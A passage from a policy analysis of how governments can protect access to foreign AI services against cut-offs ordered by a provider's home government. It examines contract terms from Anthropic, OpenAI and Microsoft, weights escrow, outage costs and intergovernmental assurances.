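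The study relied mainly on public announcements, so it could not check how the services work in practice. Stanford HAI, which published it, has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of its four authors is a consultant to Google. The study's conclusion is not favorable to those companies, however, and the French case supports it: S3NS removes Google's access to the data but still needs Google's updates. Rearranging a dependence can still be worthwhile, because a customer with months to find another supplier is much safer than one with only an evening.

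CNAS argues that governments should care less about where a system is hosted than about whether it keeps working in a crisis. It recommends keeping the most sensitive work at home under confidential computing and spreading the rest across borders on American clouds. This is good advice for physical threats such as fires and missiles, but it is weaker on legal cut-offs. Writing two months before the June order, CNAS suggested that fear of such cut-offs might be overblown. A second data centre in Ireland would not have helped Claude users that month, because Anthropic would have had to obey the same order there. CNAS was also advising the US government on how to sell more American AI abroad, and its plan would keep the buyers on American technology.

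Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, wants democracies to stop renting critical AI and instead control the data centres, chips and models it depends on. "You need to fully control it," he told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*. His company sells this kind of control. Cohere delivers its models to run on the customer's own machines, even without an internet connection, and says it cannot reach them or revoke the service.

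Gomez's sales interest does not make his argument wrong. A ministry that ran a Cohere model in its own building would have good answers to all five questions, at least until the model became outdated. It would still need chips from abroad and new versions from Canada, and it would give up the most capable models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not hand over in this way. Gomez accepts that few countries can own every layer and wants them to rely on several partners. But he also wants democracies to back a few "champions" instead of spreading their money, which could leave many governments dependent on Cohere, even though he warns in the same interview against building any system with a single point of failure.

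Full local operation makes most sense where an interruption would be dangerous and an older model is good enough, as in an emergency call centre that uses AI to translate for callers. It makes less sense for defending networks, which requires the newest models. A government could pay for both a frontier model for daily use and a local one that can take over essential work during an interruption. It would have to test the local model regularly and keep enough chips free to run it.

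## Contracts and agreements that promise continued service

A government that cannot afford a second system can ask for a promise that the first will keep running. The provider can make that promise in a contract, or its home government can make it in an agreement with the deploying country. Most customers have neither, because they buy AI on the provider's standard terms.

### What the standard terms allow

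Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer Claude "as available", with no promise of uninterrupted service. Anthropic may suspend a customer if a supplier it depends on, such as a cloud company, cuts Anthropic off, or if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service or that providing it would cost materially more. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice but accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. It can also end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice, though it gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model.

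A European ministry contracts with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, and an arbitrator in Dublin settles disputes under Irish law. A ministry in Kenya would have to argue its case in San Francisco under California law. Either ministry could recover at most the fees it had paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for the cost of buying a substitute.

The services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 is somewhat firmer, because it runs for an agreed term and OpenAI can end it early mainly for insolvency or a breach that has not been fixed. OpenAI can still suspend the service when the law requires it, without warning if necessary. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave. The version dated 1 January 2026 keeps this deadline and caps damages at 12 months' payments, according to ConductAtlas,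 a website that tracks such documents.

Five days is too short for a ministry to put hundreds of test questions to its chatbot and mark the answers. A shift in the chatbot's political answers might not count as a reduction, since the chatbot would still answer every question. Under the 2025 text, a customer who ends the contract without cause immediately owes the rest of any minimum spending it agreed to, and it is unclear whether a reduced service counts as a cause.

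Providers have a reason to limit their liability, since a company that charges a few dollars for a million words cannot also insure every hospital and bank that uses its service. Large buyers can still get better terms. In a 2024 agreement for US government buyers, OpenAI froze its usage policies at the date of signing, so later changes applied only if the agency accepted them or the law required them. But an agency could accept them merely by starting to use a new service, and the clause did not prevent changes to the model. As of May 2026, OpenAI's agreement on the US government's purchasing schedule still contained the five-day deadline.

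### Microsoft's promise to go to court

Microsoft made the best-known promise of continued service on 30 April 2025, shortly before news broke that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor had lost his email. It said it would "promptly and vigorously" contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. If it lost, European partners would keep services running, with legal rights to use backup copies of Microsoft's code stored in Switzerland.

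Microsoft's promise to go to court is the only one that is clearly in customers' contracts. Microsoft offered it to European national governments and the European Commission, and Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026), both Microsoft executives, confirm in *One year on* that it is now legally binding in those contracts. The customers named did not include cities, universities, private companies or international organisations such as the ICC. Microsoft's Swiss branch has used the vaguer phrase "all relevant government contracts", which might include some of them.

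It is harder to establish whether Microsoft has stored the copies of its code in Switzerland. Microsoft (2026) still wrote in February that it "will store" them. In April, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel did not mention the copies, but they did report a partnership to keep services running in a crisis, with Delos, the German cloud company that plans to host OpenAI's models.

Microsoft has sued the US government before, including four times under President Obama. A judge can suspend an order while a case continues, but Microsoft would have to obey it until the judge did so. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) adds that Microsoft's promise to fight in court works only if the government respects court rulings. If the government won, the service would still stop, even though Microsoft had kept its promise. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would turn to its continuity arrangements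 "if we ever find ourselves losing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Pledges to Protect European Operations and Unveils Data Center Expansion*.

Microsoft's arrangements leave a gap for AI. It promised to store copies of its own code in Switzerland but did not mention the weights of models that OpenAI and others sell through its cloud. A European partner might restart the cloud from those copies and have no GPT model to run on it. An order against one model or one customer might not count as an order to suspend "cloud operations in Europe". The US government might also use export rules to forbid Microsoft from handing over the code. The partners would be safer if they had the code, and knew how to run it, before any dispute began.

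Working with the government may restore a service faster than going to court. In a July 2026 analysis, the law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic chose this route and suggests that it might be quicker for other companies too. Anthropic's customers had their model back in less than three weeks. But they had no say in what Anthropic conceded in return, whereas a lawsuit would have forced the government to defend its order in public.

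Microsoft has promised to compensate customers if it discloses their data in violation of EU law, but its announcement contained no similar promise for customers whose service stops. In October 2026, Microsoft released a product that lets customers run AI on their own hardware, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*. This may protect them more, because a model already running on their own hardware does not depend on the outcome of a lawsuit in Washington.

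### Clauses a government could seek

Governments bargain better when their ministries buy together. A Dutch central government office negotiates agreements for all ministries with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and European cloud providers, according to Digital Government's *SLM Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and EU CSPs*. When the office raised privacy concerns about Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, Microsoft replied with a letter of commitments, one of them due by 4 April 2025. The office had leverage because it advises the rest of the government on whether to adopt such products.

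Contracts can also give a public body more time before it loses a service. Britain's Department for Education has a three-year contract with Microsoft, starting in April 2025, under which the company must give at least 90 working days' notice before ending it over unpaid bills. That is more than four months, compared with Anthropic's standard 30 days. But the clause covers payment disputes and would not help against a government order.

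In 2025, a group of procurement experts backed by the European Commission updated the EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The full version, for high-risk systems, covers documentation, human oversight, audits and explanations of how a system works. The clauses are voluntary, and public bodies have to settle liability and the governing law in the main contract. The European clauses help a buyer inspect what it has bought and the British clause gives it time, but neither was designed to keep a foreign model running through a political dispute.

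Banks have a stronger position because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to have audit rights and exit plans in their contracts for important technology services. Microsoft has a contract addendum for this purpose, but the reseller CDW's version, *Digital Operational Resilience Act (“DORA”) Variation* (2025), applies only where DORA covers the customer and only as far as DORA requires. A benefits ministry would have to negotiate for similar rights until lawmakers extended them to public bodies.

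A ministry with enough bargaining power could ask for seven kinds of protection.

| Clause | How the ministry could enforce it | Value if the home government orders a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before suspension or retirement | Ask a court to keep the service on until the notice period ends | None if the order takes effect at once |
| A frozen version for a fixed term | Compare new answers with stored ones, and withhold payment if the model has changed | High if the order covers only newer models |
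| Audit | Withhold payment if the provider turns the auditor away | Little |
| Disclosure of value changes | Charge a fixed penalty for each change the provider failed to report | None |
| Weights in escrow | Tell the holder to release them when an agreed event occurs | High if the weights are already abroad and the holder may lawfully release them |
| Help with leaving | Keep back part of the fee until the replacement works | Some, if the ministry has already copied its prompts and records |
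| Local courts | Seize the provider's local assets to collect damages | Money, but seldom the service |

A clause on changes to a model's values needs to define them precisely, because a provider could honestly regard a new tone on immigration as a minor improvement. The contract could list several hundred political and cultural questions and require the provider to send the ministry the model's answers before and after every update. A fixed penalty would spare the ministry from having to prove the financial damage from a slanted answer. The ministry would still have to discover any unreported change, so it would also need an auditor with access to the provider's update records.

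Escrow means giving something to a neutral third party, who releases it only in agreed circumstances. Software buyers have long used it for source code, in case a supplier goes bankrupt. For an AI model, the provider would deposit the weights and the software needed to run them, and the ministry using the model would receive both if, say, the service stopped for more than five days.

Providers have good reasons to refuse, since the weights are among their most valuable property and a thief could use them immediately. The ministry would also have to pay for chips to run the model. Sending weights abroad is an export, so a cautious provider would insist on an exception for government orders. With that exception, the clause would protect the ministry from Anthropic's bankruptcy but not from a repeat of June 2026.

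### What 18 days of downtime would be worth

About 18 days of the June shutdown fell within that 30-day month. For a service that depended on Fable 5 and had no backup, availability would have been:

(30 − 18) ÷ 30 = 40%

Cloud contracts often promise about 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. An eighteen-day outage would be about 600 times as long. If the supplier misses the target, it usually gives the customer a service credit, which is a discount on the bill.

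Suppose the benefits ministry pays $20,000 a month for its chatbot and the contract gives it a credit of half that, $10,000, after a serious failure. The chatbot normally handles 10,000 conversations a day, so an 18-day outage prevents 180,000 of them. If one in five of those conversations becomes a ten-minute phone call to the ministry instead, staff spend 6,000 hours answering calls. At $50 an hour, that costs $300,000, or 30 times the credit. It is also more than the $240,000 the ministry pays in a year, which is the most it could recover under a typical cap on damages.

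The ministry would probably receive nothing, because Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for suspensions and for events beyond its reasonable control. The ministry would also have to attempt an informal settlement for 45 days before starting arbitration, or 60 under OpenAI's 2025 agreement. It could ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime, but the judge would face the same conflict with American law.

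Switching to another model would have avoided most of the phone calls, but it also takes work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers in June to find every program that might call the two models, including those that automatically choose the newest version. Customers also had to check whether a substitute met their data rules, testing procedures and promises to their own customers. A ministry using a fixed older version of Claude could have skipped this work because Anthropic's earlier models stayed online.

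No contract wording can exempt a provider from its home government's orders. A German contract could require Anthropic to keep serving a ministry whatever Washington orders. If Anthropic stopped, a German court could award damages and might seize its money in Germany. But Anthropic would still stop and pay the damages, because continuing would risk prosecution at home, as it would for Microsoft if it served a sanctioned court official. Altman told leaders at the G7 summit in June that OpenAI "will be governed by the laws of the United States", according to Axios' *New global order*.

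A contract can still specify who pays for an interruption and how the provider must prepare for one. It could require Anthropic to keep the ministry's prompts working on a French or open-weight model, test that backup every quarter, and cover the extra cost if the ministry has to use it. Anthropic would charge for this as an insurer would. The price could be high, because an order like the one in June affects every foreign customer on the same day, and Anthropic would have to pay them all at once.

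### What governments have promised one another

Only the US government can promise not to issue such an order. European leaders sought such an assurance at the same summit, asking Washington to treat them as "trusted partners" with access to the latest models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that this access was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected. The National reports that the partners could be countries or companies, and that diplomats called the talks "delicate and evolving".

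Who benefits would depend on whether Washington approved countries or individual companies. If it approved Italy as a trusted partner, a small hospital in Calabria could expect to keep its AI model. If it approved companies one at a time, a large Italian bank might qualify while the hospital did not. American officials would probably prefer to approve companies, since they could drop one without offending a whole country.

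A promise made at the G7 would be political, with no court to enforce it. Members still keep many such promises. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, puts their compliance with summit commitments on AI and quantum computing at 74%, and with the 2025 commitments on AI, quantum and digital at 91%. The United States scored 76% and 84% respectively. But a pledge to cooperate on research is easier to keep than one that limits what a president may do in a security emergency, so these scores may be a poor guide to whether members would keep a promise of access.

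The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, invites groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers packages of chips, cloud services and models, and helps the companies with finance and diplomacy. The packages must comply with American export controls, the same body of law that Lutnick used against Anthropic. A buyer could therefore get a cheaper loan for its data centre without any assurance of access to next year's models.

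In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy that created no legal obligations. The United States reportedly suspended work on it three months later because of trade disputes. When Starmer asked for an exemption from the June order, he could appeal to the two countries' friendship but had no treaty right to one.

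The Pax Silica partnership deals mainly with physical goods. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes a project of up to $50 million to certify shipments of chips and minerals so that they move faster, starting with a pilot in Panama. The project does not cover access to AI models.

Stanford FSI discusses a bargain called "assured access", in which the United States would guarantee a country access to frontier AI for the few tasks that need it, in return for commitments on safety and security. But many governments do not trust American assurances, especially ones that the next president could abandon. Many countries also have little to bargain with. India has valuable data and Brazil has energy, but a threat to withhold such a resource may work only once, because providers then look for other suppliers.

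| Instrument | What it is | Does it bind the United States? | Who could invoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trusted partners" | A proposal at the June 2026 G7 summit | No | Nobody |
| American AI Exports Program | An executive order of July 2025 | It binds federal agencies until a president changes it | No foreign buyer |
| Technology Prosperity Deal | A memorandum signed in September 2025 | No | Britain, but only politically |
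| "Assured access" | An idea from researchers | No | Nobody |

A treaty would be stronger than any of these, but the US government would almost certainly insist on a national security exception, as it does in trade agreements. Negotiations would be more useful if they focused on limiting that exception. The US might agree to give written reasons within a few days, to let an emergency order lapse after two weeks unless officials renewed it, and to let allied safety institutes keep their access while the order was in force. Under those terms, Britain's AI Security Institute could have continued its tests in June.

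Anthropic has made such exemptions easier to carry out. HSF Kramer notes that during the shutdown Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect information about users' citizenship. If Anthropic can tell a British user from a Russian one, it can apply an exemption for Britain. It could also cut off all foreigners while still serving Americans, and the US government would then hear far fewer complaints from its own voters and companies.

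### Rights for the people who use the systems

Claimants who use the benefits chatbot could not enforce any of these promises. Anthropic's commercial terms benefit only Anthropic and its customer, here the ministry. Microsoft promised governments that it would litigate, and it lets only "qualified authorities" inspect its source code. Under agreements between states, each government normally decides whether to complain, and it may stay silent for reasons unrelated to the people affected.

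Guaranteed access to AI could strengthen a government against its own people. If the United States guaranteed the Emirati government's supply of AI, residents would gain no say in how officials used it, and officials could more easily ignore American objections because the United States had promised not to cut it off.

Contracts could protect users better. Many legal systems let two parties create rights for a third, so the ministry and the provider could agree that claimants may see a public log of changes to the chatbot and report errors to an independent auditor. The ministry could also insist on publishing the audit results. Governments seldom volunteer for such scrutiny, so these terms would probably need support from a parliament or a court.

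National law already gives users some rights that do not depend on the contract. A claimant who receives the wrong benefit can usually appeal against the ministry's decision, whichever company's model was involved. Consumer law also protects people in the EU who have their own ChatGPT account. If the provider makes the service noticeably worse for them, they generally have 30 days to leave without charge, several times as long as OpenAI gives a business customer to decide. But they have no right to keep the old model, and an Estonian pupil who uses ChatGPT through a school account has no contract of their own to end.
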